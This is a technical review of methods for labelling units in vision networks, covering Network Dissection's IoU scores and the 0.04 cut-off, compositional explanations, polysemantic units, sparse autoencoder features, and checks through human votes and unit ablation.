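With 0.5% of pixels active, pixels added to a concept at random have an active-to-inactive ratio of about 0.005, so they lower any IoU above that. But a broader concept usually adds related things, and the unit may respond weakly to some of them. To raise an IoU of 0.5, the added pixels must include more than one active pixel for every two inactive ones, compared with more than one for every 20 at an IoU of 0.05.

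Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and dogs cover 1,100, with 100 pixels in common. The IoU for "dog" is 100/2,000, or 0.050. Other animals cover another 1,000 pixels, and the unit is active on 60 of them. The IoU for "animal" is 160/2,940, or 0.054, so the unit is labeled "animal". This label has some basis, because the unit responds to other animals far more often than chance would predict. But it hides the stronger response to dogs, and a unit with a high enough IoU for "dog" would have received the narrower label.

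Oikarinen and colleagues also repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories from WordNet. The IoU fell for 99.8% of the output units of an ImageNet classifier. Training fits each of those units to its own class, so they match their labels much better than hidden units do. Nobody knows the correct labels for hidden units, so the researchers used the concept with the highest IoU for each one. Choosing labels this way favors the IoU, which partly explains its near-perfect results on hidden units.

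Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing both tests doesn't make a score good, although failing either is a reason not to rely on it alone. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but is sensitive to adding 1 to every activation, which doesn't change what a unit responds to. On units for bird attributes, this addition lowered its success at picking out the correct labels from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. The IoU didn't change, because its threshold moves up with the activations.

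### Scores on units with a known function

The measure in that example comes from a separate comparison on units whose correct label is known, most of them output units that each stand for a class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every unit against every concept and ranked all the pairs by score. The result is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, and close to 0 if the order is random. Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, AUPRC 0.841 and the IoU 0.814. Detection accuracy, which fails the missing-labels test, scored 0.804, close to the IoU, and activation coverage scored 0.672.

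IoU probably does worse than correlation because the activation threshold discards differences in strength among active inputs and among inactive ones. Oikarinen and colleagues add that it is hard to find one threshold that works well for all units. They chose the best threshold for each setting on a small sample of the units, whereas Network Dissection always uses 0.5%, so its IoU might have scored worse than 0.814.

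Results for one ImageNet classifier again show how misleading activation coverage can be. With the original 1,000 classes, which don't overlap, activation coverage and IoU both reached 0.999. When the researchers added 400 units and concepts for broader categories, IoU fell only to 0.876, but activation coverage fell to 0.083, because it gives a broad category a perfect score for every unit whose concept falls within that category.

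Every score does poorly when concepts overlap. In one setting, IoU reached 0.279 and correlation 0.468 on units fitted to detect bird attributes such as wing colour. Many birds share these attributes, so a wrong attribute can fit nearly as well as the right one. The concepts in Broden also overlap, so this poor result is more relevant to Network Dissection than the near-perfect one on separate classes.

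These experiments used labels for whole images or single words, not pixels. The reasoning behind the two tests also applies to pixels, but the figure of 0.814 may not, because coarse activation maps and inaccurate masks add further errors. Correlation could also be computed pixel by pixel, and a unit's label is worth rechecking if the concept with the highest correlation differs from the one with the highest IoU.

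### What an IoU of 0.04 means

If a unit's mask and a concept's mask are the same size and have an IoU of 0.04, their overlap covers 2 × 0.04/1.04, or about 7.7%, of each mask. About 92% of the unit's active pixels lie outside the concept, and the unit misses the same share of the concept's pixels.

When the masks differ in size, the same score can describe very different units. Each row below is a unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels and has an IoU of exactly 0.04:

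| Share of pixels the concept fills | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Activation coverage compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 100% | 200 times |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 15 times |
| 6% | 50% | 4.2% | 8 times |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% | 8 times |

The unit in the last row is active only on its concept, while the unit in the first row is active almost entirely on other things. Reporting activation coverage and detection accuracy alongside the IoU would distinguish them.

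The last column gives the best evidence for the cut-off. If a unit's active pixels fell at random, its activation coverage would equal the share of pixels that the concept fills. Every unit in the table has at least eight times that coverage, so a score of 0.04 is a poor match but well above chance. Beating chance is a weak requirement for a label, though, because things in photographs occur together. A unit that responds to pillows will overlap with beds far more than chance predicts.

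Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the IoU cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that the original paper doesn't explain it. He adds that the best examples in that paper reach an IoU of only about 0.30, and that only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off even in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors. Up to 37 ResNet units match the same concept, "airplane". He concludes that the evidence for single units representing human concepts is very weak.

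Freiesleben reads an IoU of 0.30 as a match of only 30%, but two masks of equal size with that score each cover 46% of the other. Zhou and colleagues report bus and airplane detectors above 0.25 in ResNet and DenseNet, which is at least 40% by the same measure. Even an ideal unit would lose some overlap because its activation map is too coarse to follow an outline. Scores of 0.25 or 0.30 are therefore respectable for this method, but they come from the best units and are little evidence about a unit that scores 0.05.

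The claim that few units pass is harder to judge, because Freiesleben gives no figure. Zhou and colleagues plot the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units. If he relied on that ratio, he underestimated the share of units that pass, because 37 airplane units count as one detector in it. Having 37 airplane units isn't necessarily a fault, since Zhou and colleagues observe that units with the same label in one network can differ in what they respond to visually. Some of the 37 may respond to different views of an airplane, which the shared label doesn't show.

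His complaint about the missing explanation is fair, because neither Bau and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues derive the 0.04 cut-off from anything, such as the overlap score at which people begin to agree with the labels.

### Comparisons with another cut-off

Bau and colleagues argue that the exact cut-off matters little, because changing it alters how many units count as detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. This is a good answer to the suspicion that they chose 0.04 to make ResNet come out ahead of AlexNet, but it doesn't help decide whether a unit with an IoU of 0.05 deserves its label. The order could be the same even if half of the labels near the cut-off were wrong in every network.

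Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, provide figures for the two extremes. They labelled two versions of VGG16, both trained on ImageNet, with the cut-off of 0.04 and with none. Each of the two layers they examined has 512 filters, or units. Without a cut-off, every filter gets a label, however low its IoU. They count the different concepts among the labels:

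| Version of VGG16 | Layer | Concepts without a cut-off | Concepts with IoU above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchVision | conv4_3 | 114 | 51 |
| Network Dissection | conv4_3 | 118 | 47 |
| TorchVision | conv5_3 | 144 | 96 |
| Network Dissection | conv5_3 | 144 | 102 |

The cut-off removes more than half of the concepts in conv4_3 and about a third in conv5_3, because no filter in the layer matched them with an IoU above 0.04.

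The deeper layer has more concepts with or without the cut-off, as the argument about stable orderings predicts. The order of the two networks in conv4_3 changes, however. The Network Dissection version has four more concepts than the other network without the cut-off and four fewer with it. Such a small difference between two near-identical networks is probably unimportant, but it suggests that the ordering is reliable only when the gap is large.

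The cut-off has a bigger effect on the mix of concepts that conv4_3 appears to contain. Without it, the TorchVision network has 35 object concepts, 34 parts and 31 textures in that layer. With it, 10 objects, 15 parts and 22 textures remain. A researcher would describe the layer as an even mixture without the cut-off and as mainly a texture layer with it. This may be partly because textures are scored only on texture images, which gives them an advantage. Conclusions about which concepts a layer contains can therefore change with the cut-off even when the ranking of networks is stable.

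Chormai and colleagues dropped the cut-off in their main experiments so that every filter belonged to some concept. This was convenient for dividing up a whole layer, but some filters were labeled with concepts they barely overlapped.

### The margin over the second concept

The margin, which is the highest IoU minus the second highest, shows how close another concept came to being the unit's label. The label and its IoU alone don't show this. The margin is 0.33 for the "pet" unit but only 0.02 between "grass" and "tree" in the first worked example.

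Suppose a unit has an IoU of 0.041 for "bed" and 0.039 for "sofa". It counts as a bed detector but not a sofa detector, although the two scores are practically equal. Another unit scores 0.041 for "bed" and 0.010 for its second concept. Both units get the same label with the same IoU, but the first unit's label could easily change to "sofa" with a slightly different sample of images.

Sampling error roughly limits how small a margin between two scores can be trusted. The standard error estimated earlier for an IoU of 0.05 was about 0.002. If the errors in two such scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.003, so a margin below 0.006 could easily be due to chance. The errors aren't independent, because both scores use the same activations. Resampling the images and recomputing the margin each time avoids that assumption.

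A wide margin protects a label against small disturbances, but the label can still change with a different kind of probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled units with both ADE20K and Pascal. Unit 383 had a margin of at most 0.005 on ADE20K, so its change from "bed" to "curtain" on Pascal is not surprising. But unit 239 changed from "pool table" to "horse" even though "horse" had scored 0.058 lower than "pool table" on ADE20K.

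Margins would also help to interpret labels that change during training. Zhou and colleagues further trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, and the labels of 117 of the 256 conv5 units changed. For most of the 117, the old and new concepts looked alike, with similar shapes in 47 cases, similar textures in 31 and similar colours in 18. One unit first detected white dogs and was then labelled "white", "crystalline" and finally "waterfall".

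Such a unit may have learned something new, or it may have responded to bright, white texture throughout, while small changes in the scores altered which white thing ranked first. We can't tell which from the labels alone. The new label would be weak evidence that the unit had changed if "waterfall" had been a close second from the start, and much stronger evidence if the IoU for "waterfall" had risen from almost nothing while the score for dogs fell sharply.

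The margin should be reported with the name of the second concept, because a small margin is sometimes harmless. If the top two are "bus" and "autobus", the vocabulary has two names for one thing and either label will do. If they are "bed" and "pillow", many of the same active pixels may count towards both, and it is unclear how specific the label should be. A large margin can also be uninformative when the vocabulary is short. In the chest X-ray study, which used 14 concepts, the top concept may score far higher than the rest only because the list contains nothing similar.

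Publishing the second concept takes almost no extra work, since the program has already computed the IoU of every concept to find the highest. The second concept is most useful when the top two are unrelated, such as "bed" and "bus", and different active pixels fall on each. The unit then probably responds to both, and a label with only the top concept omits about as much of the unit's response as it covers.

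## Units that respond to several concepts

Network Dissection labels a unit with only the concept that has the highest IoU, even if the unit responds to several. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the pixels of three concepts that never overlap. Its IoU with each concept is then that concept's share of their combined pixels. If the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, the unit's label has an IoU of 0.40, which is very high for this method, but the label leaves out 60% of the unit's active pixels. The label is whichever of the three concepts covers the most pixels in the probe dataset, so a different set of images could change it.

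### Three reasons for a mixed response

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier with combinations of concepts. Some units responded to a broader category than any listed concept. Unit 310, for example, got the label "sink OR bathtub OR toilet". "Sink" alone would be too narrow, but adding "bathroom fixture" to the vocabulary would solve the problem.

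Other units responded to a visual feature that different objects share. Unit 102 got the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects belong to no common category, but Mu and Andreas saw vertical rails in all of them, and Broden has no masks for vertical rails. The label "cradle" would be much more misleading for unit 102 than "sink" is for unit 310.

Unit 314 had the label "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Mu and Andreas found nothing that connected the three concepts and classed the unit as polysemantic. Even a larger vocabulary would not contain a single word that describes such a unit.

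Network Dissection would give each of these units one label and one IoU score, and its output would not distinguish the three cases. The difference matters for predicting how a unit will respond to a new object. The fixtures unit should be active on a urinal and the rails unit on the bars of a prison cell, but the label of a polysemantic unit gives no basis for such a prediction.

### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

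Mu and Andreas kept the 2017 method's activation masks and overlap score but allowed labels to be logical formulas. The mask for "water OR river" contains every pixel marked as either one, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue pixels. Later papers call these labels compositional explanations.

There are far too many formulas to score them all. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) puts the number with up to three Broden concepts at about 15 billion. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each step. The program first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then extends each of these with every other concept, using AND, OR and NOT, scores the results and again keeps the best ten. It repeats this until the formulas reach a set length.

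For unit 483, "water" had an IoU of 0.14 and "river" 0.08. Joining them with OR gave 0.15, and adding "AND NOT blue" gave 0.16. The last gain was small, but the exclusion of blue reflected a real effect on predictions. The unit contributes to the prediction "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the predictions of several networks changed from "swimming hole" to "grotto".

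The average IoU across all units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Gains beyond ten concepts were small. Some units improved much more than the average, such as unit 106, which Network Dissection labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, which the label "bullring" doesn't show. Even so, an average of 0.099 is low, since two masks of equal size with that IoU cover only 18% of each other.

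A unit's response to a second concept can also affect what the network predicts. One unit that contributes to the prediction "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the prediction changed to "clean room". The same change did not work on other networks, so this combination of responses is probably specific to the network they studied.

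Beam search can miss the best formula because it can't return to a candidate it has dropped. La Rosa and Gilpin wrote an algorithm guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, and compared it with a beam search that kept five candidates. The beam search returned a different formula for 9% of units in a ResNet18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet161. The scores differed little. Among the ResNet units with different formulas, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal algorithm.

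Labels with the same IoU can suggest different behavior. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, even though the dataset has no such examples. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but doesn't suggest that exception.

Limiting a formula's length can also exclude concepts that match the unit, because stronger concepts fill the available places, as La Rosa and Gilpin point out in their open-vocabulary study. For one unit in their bird classifier, they ran the search separately on different subsets of the vocabulary. One run showed which species and colours the unit responded to, and another showed which parts of the bird.

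### How many units are polysemantic

Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and looked at the corresponding images. They judged 40 units (31%) to be polysemantic, meaning that at least some of the concepts were unrelated. They sorted the other 88 as follows:

| Type of unit | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related words and a common appearance | 50 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower |
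| Common appearance only | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

With a sample of 128, the sampling error on 31% is about 8 percentage points either way. Judging which units are polysemantic introduces more uncertainty. A person who didn't notice the vertical rails would have called unit 102 polysemantic, and if all 28 units in its row were reclassified, the share would rise to 53%. Some units counted as polysemantic could also be judged not to be. One of the examples given is "bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront", although many bakeries have shopfronts.

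La Rosa and colleagues later inspected 128 units in the same way but considered all five of their activation ranges. They classified a unit as polysemantic unless its labels in every range were related. About 85% of the units were polysemantic by this criterion. They warn that the evaluation is subjective and that the number is only an indication.

The two counts are compatible, because a unit with five labels has more chances to include an unrelated concept. If 31% of units had a mixed label in each activation range, and the ranges were independent, then 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, would have a mixed label in at least one. Real ranges are not independent, and La Rosa and colleagues also counted units whose labels made sense within each range but were unrelated across ranges. Even so, the calculation shows that the 85% figure is not evidence that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones. That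 figure also depends on how one treats the default labels produced by random activity, for example whether "black or blue or grey" counts as related to "street".

### Why longer formulas score higher

Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best IoU, because the program can always keep the shorter one. As with broader labels, adding a concept can raise a low IoU even if the unit is active on only a small part of that concept. With over a thousand concepts to choose from, the program nearly always finds one that raises the IoU.

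The unit from the first worked example has 200 active pixels, 100 on trees and 60 on grass, and is labeled "grass", with an IoU of 60/540, or 0.111. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "picnic blanket", which covers 20 other pixels, three of them active. The label "grass OR picnic blanket" has an IoU of 63/557, or 0.113, so it scores higher than "grass", although the unit is inactive on 85% of the blanket pixels and only 1.5% of its active pixels are on the blanket.

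Adding "tree" instead would explain another 50% of the unit's activity. It would also add 900 inactive pixels, though, so "grass OR tree" would score 160/1,440, again 0.111. The search would therefore choose the picnic blanket, and adding "tree" afterwards would lower the score. A longer formula can thus include a trivial response and still omit the strongest one.

Averages from real units also suggest that the extra concepts add little. In the ResNet18 that La Rosa and colleagues studied, formulas of up to three concepts raised the mean IoU by more than half but barely changed activation coverage. Among images with activity above the threshold, the share in which some of that activity overlapped the label was 0.14 with either one concept or three. In the optimal-search paper, La Rosa and Gilpin remark that their estimate of the highest reachable IoU would approach 1 if formula length were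 unlimited.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object to using the same score to choose a formula and to judge it. They propose judging it by how consistently the unit responds to what the formula describes. Their measure, "detection accuracy", is the share of images containing the label in which the activation mask overlaps the label anywhere. It counts images, whereas the ratio of the same name in the worked example counts pixels.

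The table compares single-concept labels with three-concept formulas on four scene classifiers. It gives the percentage of units for which each kind of label scored higher. For the remaining units, the two scored the same.

| Network | Formula has higher IoU | Formula has higher detection accuracy | Single concept has higher detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
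| AlexNet | 100% | 60.9% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45.3% | 53.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 42.8% | 56.5% |

The formula almost always has a higher IoU than the single concept, but it has higher detection accuracy for only about half the units. As Makinwa and colleagues lengthened the formulas to ten concepts, IoU generally rose and detection accuracy generally fell. They conclude that their measure shows whether the extra concepts have any value.

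This conclusion is too generous because detection accuracy is biased toward short labels. When two concepts appear in different images, the score of "A OR B" is a weighted average of the two separate scores, so it can't exceed the higher one. Suppose a sports-ground unit responds to 9 of 10 bullring images and 80 of 100 pitch images. "Bullring" scores 0.90 and "bullring OR pitch" scores 89/110, or 0.81, even though the longer label describes the unit better. Detection accuracy also doesn't count the unit's responses outside the label, which is why the pixel version failed the missing-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues.

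Makinwa and colleagues found a more limited use for detection accuracy. When they used it to choose labels from the candidates in the beam, 438 of the 512 ResNet-18 units got a single concept, and the scores became less closely related to the classifier's accuracy. They then let IoU choose the concepts and used detection accuracy only to decide when to stop adding them. This gave 245 units a single concept, which the researchers judged to sum up the longer formula for 179 of them. The stopping rule would not reliably remove the picnic blanket, because even a weak response counts as a detection if it touches the blanket at all. The rule would also leave out a second concept that the unit really does respond to, if that response is less consistent than the first.

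### How often labelled units are active on other things

Every measure of a label's fit depends on what the unit does when the concept is absent. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measures this directly for the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50V2 scene classifier. Each unit in this dense layer produces one number for the whole image, so there is no activation map to compare with a concept mask. A program chose each label by searching about two million Wikipedia-derived categories for one that fits the images that activate the unit.

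The researchers collected pictures from Google Images by using the labels as search terms. For each unit, they counted how many pictures of the labelled concept activated it at all, and how many other pictures activated it at all or above a given share of its maximum activation:

| Label | Unit | Concept pictures, any activity | Other pictures, any activity | Other pictures, above 20% of maximum | Other pictures, above 40% of maximum |
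|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross walk | 1 | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Building | 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% |
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% |
| Mountain | 43 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 64.2% | 23.1% |
| Skyscraper | 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 20.6% | 5.8% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 26, 54 and 63 together | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.02% |

Unit 43 has two labels, "mountain" and "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a main road). It is active on nearly every picture of either concept, but in each label's test it is also active on more than 80% of the pictures without that concept. Weak activity in this unit is therefore very little evidence that a picture shows either one.

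These percentages are the share of pictures without the concept that activate the unit. The paper calls them error margins and misinterprets them as the share of detections that are wrong. Unit 62, labelled "buffet", exceeds 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and the unit responds to all 10, it also responds to about 123 of the other 990, so 92% of its detections are wrong. For a rare concept, even a small percentage in the table can mean that something else causes most of the unit's responses.

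The percentages also depend on which images are tested. The researchers repeated the test on 1,050 ADE20K images, after paid annotators had added missing labels. They hypothesised that units would activate on images without the labelled concept no more often than they had with Google Images. This held for 28 of 33 labels at 20% of maximum activation, but for only 18 at 40%. The "cross walk" unit exceeded 40% on 9.8% of the ADE20K images without a crosswalk, compared with 1.5% of those from Google. Users who want to know how often a label will mislead have to measure this on the kind of images the network will receive.

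### One concept spread over many units

The last row of the table shows that four skyscraper units together are far more selective than one. This suggests that the network may represent a concept through a group of units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested this with Broden's masks, mainly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They started from the concept and looked for the units that best mark it, whereas Network Dissection starts from the unit.

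For each of 682 concepts, they first found the single unit whose activation mask had the highest IoU with the concept on a training set. They then trained a weighted combination of all the units in the layer to mark the same concept:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

The indicator is 1 where unit $k$ exceeds its activation threshold and 0 elsewhere, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much that activity counts for or against the concept. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and a pixel belongs to the predicted mask if that number exceeds one half. Using a single unit is the special case where only one weight is nonzero. Fong and Vedaldi compared the two masks on separate validation images that contained the concept, so a combination couldn't score higher merely by memorising the training images.

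The combination did at least as well as the best single unit for most concepts in every layer:

| Layer of AlexNet | Concepts for which the combination's IoU was equal or higher |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% |
| conv2 | 86.8% |
| conv3 | 84.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% |
| conv5 | 75.7% |

For some colours, a combination of units did up to four times as well as the best single unit. Across several networks, combinations improved performance by a factor of two to four in those trained with labels and five to six in those trained without them. The concepts for which a single unit did better mostly had fewer than 100 training images or covered less than 1% of the picture, which made the combination's weights hard to learn. The 24% of concepts for which combinations failed to beat the best unit in conv5 are therefore weak evidence that one unit is enough.

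Few concepts needed the whole layer. In conv5, which has 256 units, performance peaked with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For 82% of concepts in conv5, units with a higher single-unit IoU also tended to get a higher positive weight. A unit labelled "dog" therefore probably helps to represent dogs, along with several other units.

Fong and Vedaldi found many images in which the best unit for a concept had an IoU of zero, often because no activation passed the threshold. The inactivity of a unit labelled "dog" is poor evidence that the network has failed to detect a dog, because other units may have responded.

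They also counted how often the same unit was the best match for several concepts. Unit 66 in conv5 was the best match for sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torso of a grazing animal. Some of this sharing is unavoidable. With 682 concepts and 256 units, each unit must be the best match for 2.7 concepts on average, even if it has one clear meaning. Unit 66 is better evidence of sharing than the count, because its three concepts are visibly related.

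These results are consistent with the rotation test of Bau and colleagues, in which random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than single units did. Fong and Vedaldi's mixtures weren't random, because they trained the weights of each one to match a particular concept. Single units match concepts better than random mixtures do, but not as well as these trained mixtures. Training the weights shows that the units contain information about the concept, but not whether the network itself uses that mixture.

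### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve the problems of units with several meanings and concepts spread over several units. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from more features than the layer has units, with only a few features active for any input. If each feature had one meaning, a single label would describe a feature better than it describes an ordinary unit.

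*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for individual image patches and displays a feature's activity on each patch like a segmentation mask. This display can show where in an image the feature is active, but it doesn't measure how well that area matches an independent mask.

For each of several image regions, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) finds the feature with the highest overlap score (IoU), once in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and once in a version trained to produce more coherent features. The new version scored higher in every example shown. In one picture, its "banana" feature covered much more of the fruit than the ordinary feature, which covered only scattered parts. But these are selected examples, and each match is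 for one region of one picture, so a feature that matches a banana perfectly in one picture could still respond to taxis in another.

Larger tests use labels for whole images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on image representations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used the F1 score to compare the images that activated each feature with human annotations of bird attributes and everyday objects. Groups of up to three features consistently matched an annotated concept better than the best single feature did. For instance, "striped belly" might be split between a feature for stripes and one for bellies. Even these groups scored lower than a classifier trained directly on the original representation.

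The number of features complicates such comparisons. Klotz and colleagues found that autoencoders with random weights matched concepts better as they grew, because a larger set of features contains more chance matches, so they subtracted this chance score. They also edited images to make pairs that differed in one attribute, and checked whether the matched features changed in the right direction. For one type of autoencoder trained on birds, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature can therefore fit its label well across a dataset without responding to what the label names.

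Other results are more encouraging but don't test the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the 16 images that most activate each of about 12,000 features. Only 16,000 of 75 million pairs of features shared any of these images. The features are clearly different from one another, but each could still respond to several unrelated things. The paper also scores how similar a feature's most activating images are to each other. Klotz and colleagues found that this score, averaged over all features, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from random activations.

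A feature that responds to several classes may still fit a single broader label. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) checks whether the ImageNet classes that activate a feature fill a common category in the dataset's hierarchy. One stray class can distort this check, because the smallest category that includes it may be far larger than the one that fits the others. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) suggests that training features to be sparse may also spread the evidence for a concept over more patches, because it shrinks the strongest activations relative to moderate ones. If so, the choice of activation threshold would affect sparse features at least as much as ordinary units.

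None of these results compares a layer's own units with its sparse-autoencoder features on the same concept masks, so they don't show that single labels fit the features better. A fair comparison would label every feature, including those that match nothing, and report activation coverage as well as IoU. Picking the best feature for each concept would favour the autoencoder even if its features were no clearer, because 12,000 features offer many more chances of a good match than 512 units.

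## Checking labels with human raters and interventions

Network Dissection chooses each label by its overlap score, so a high score isn't independent evidence that the label is right. Some researchers have asked people whether the labels fit. Others have switched units off and on, or tested labels on images that weren't used to choose them.

### Blind votes on AlexNet's labels

Zhou and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge the labels of AlexNet's units. Each worker saw fifteen images with a unit's most active patches highlighted, and voted on whether a word or short phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people. The phrases appeared in random order, and the workers didn't know where each one came from.

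The human phrases came from an earlier study in which three people described each unit. Zhou and colleagues kept the most common description or, where the three disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. The table gives the average share of "yes" votes:

| Layer | Units tested | Human phrases | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
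| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels do best in conv5, the layer that most studies label, but even there they score 20 points lower than the human phrases. The gap depends on the type of concept. For the 114 object units in conv5, the human phrases got 90% and the automatic labels 75%. For the 21 scene units, the automatic labels did slightly better, with 86% against 81%. For the 23 texture units, the automatic labels got only 39%, against 96% for the human phrases. Since people could describe those texture units, the problem must be the automatic labels. This may be because the method scores textures only on texture images, so a unit can get a texture label that doesn't fit what it responds to in other images.

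Before the vote, workers checked the human descriptions, and Zhou and colleagues dropped every unit whose description failed. If the automatic labels of the dropped units had been counted as receiving no votes, the average for automatic labels would fall from 71% to 54% in conv5 and from 37% to 22% in conv1. Dropping these units also favors the human phrases, because the remaining ones had already passed a similar check and the automatic labels had not. The true gap between human and automatic labels may therefore be smaller than the table shows, though both sets of scores are probably too high for the layer as a whole.

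A vote of this kind can't decide between labels like "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines", because a worker could reasonably approve both. Images of blinds and staircases would help tell the two labels apart, but they may not be among the images that activate the unit most.

The results also depend on which images people see and what they are asked to look for. Gale and colleagues showed people synthetic images, generated to activate one AlexNet unit as strongly as possible, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for only 4.3% of conv5 units, compared with 59.3% of output units. Zhou and colleagues found that people accepted a description for 76% of conv5 units. The two results are compatible, since Gale and colleagues told participants to answer no for colours and textures, and synthetic images are harder to recognise than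 photographs. A claim like "most units are interpretable" is therefore hard to assess without knowing the question that people answered.

### Removing units from a classifier

In 2020, Bau and colleagues forced units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 scene classifier to output zero, without retraining it, and measured how well the network could still tell each scene class from all the others. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of the class's pictures that the network recognises and the share of other pictures that it correctly rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

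These are the results for ski resorts. The last column is ordinary accuracy over all 365 classes, for which guessing gives 0.27%.

| Units removed, of 512 | Balanced accuracy, ski resort | Accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's balanced accuracy on ski resorts was 81.4%, which means it recognised about 63% of them if it correctly rejected nearly all other pictures. Under the same assumption, removing the four units cut that share to about 28%, and removing twenty cut it to about 7%.

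Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing them on other images, so the ranking didn't just reflect chance features of the test set. The last row is a useful control, because removing 492 units reduced accuracy on ski resorts less than removing the four highest-ranked units. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

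This is strong evidence that the classifier depends on a few units for each scene. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect and then looked at their labels. Suppose the "snow" unit responds to any bright white surface. Removing it would still make the classifier worse at recognizing ski resorts, but it might also make it worse at recognizing hospital rooms. The full list of classes that lose accuracy is therefore a better test of a label than one class that fits it.

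Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish what activates a unit from how its activity affects the network's output, and the two may need different descriptions. For a classifier, a Network Dissection label describes what activates the unit, while removing the unit tests what its activity does. A unit might respond to both snow and sand, while later layers use it only to identify ski resorts because other units already identify beaches. The label "snow" would then describe the unit's role in predictions well but omit its response to sand.

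Bau and colleagues also studied an adversarial attack, a change to a picture that is too small to see but makes the network misclassify the picture. The attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It lowered the activity of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised that of units for beds, heads and sofas in places where the picture had none. The labels made the attack easy to follow, but they don't hold for pictures designed to mislead the network.

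### Whether selective units matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, raised a more basic doubt about studying single units. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which compares its mean activation on the class that activates it most, $\mu_{\max}$, with its mean activation on all other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

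A unit's class selectivity is 0 if it is equally active on all classes and 1 if it is active on only one. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity was a poor predictor of a unit's importance to the task, and suggested that a network may not need selective units to perform well. If so, accurate labels could still explain little, because the units easiest to name might not be the ones that matter for the task.

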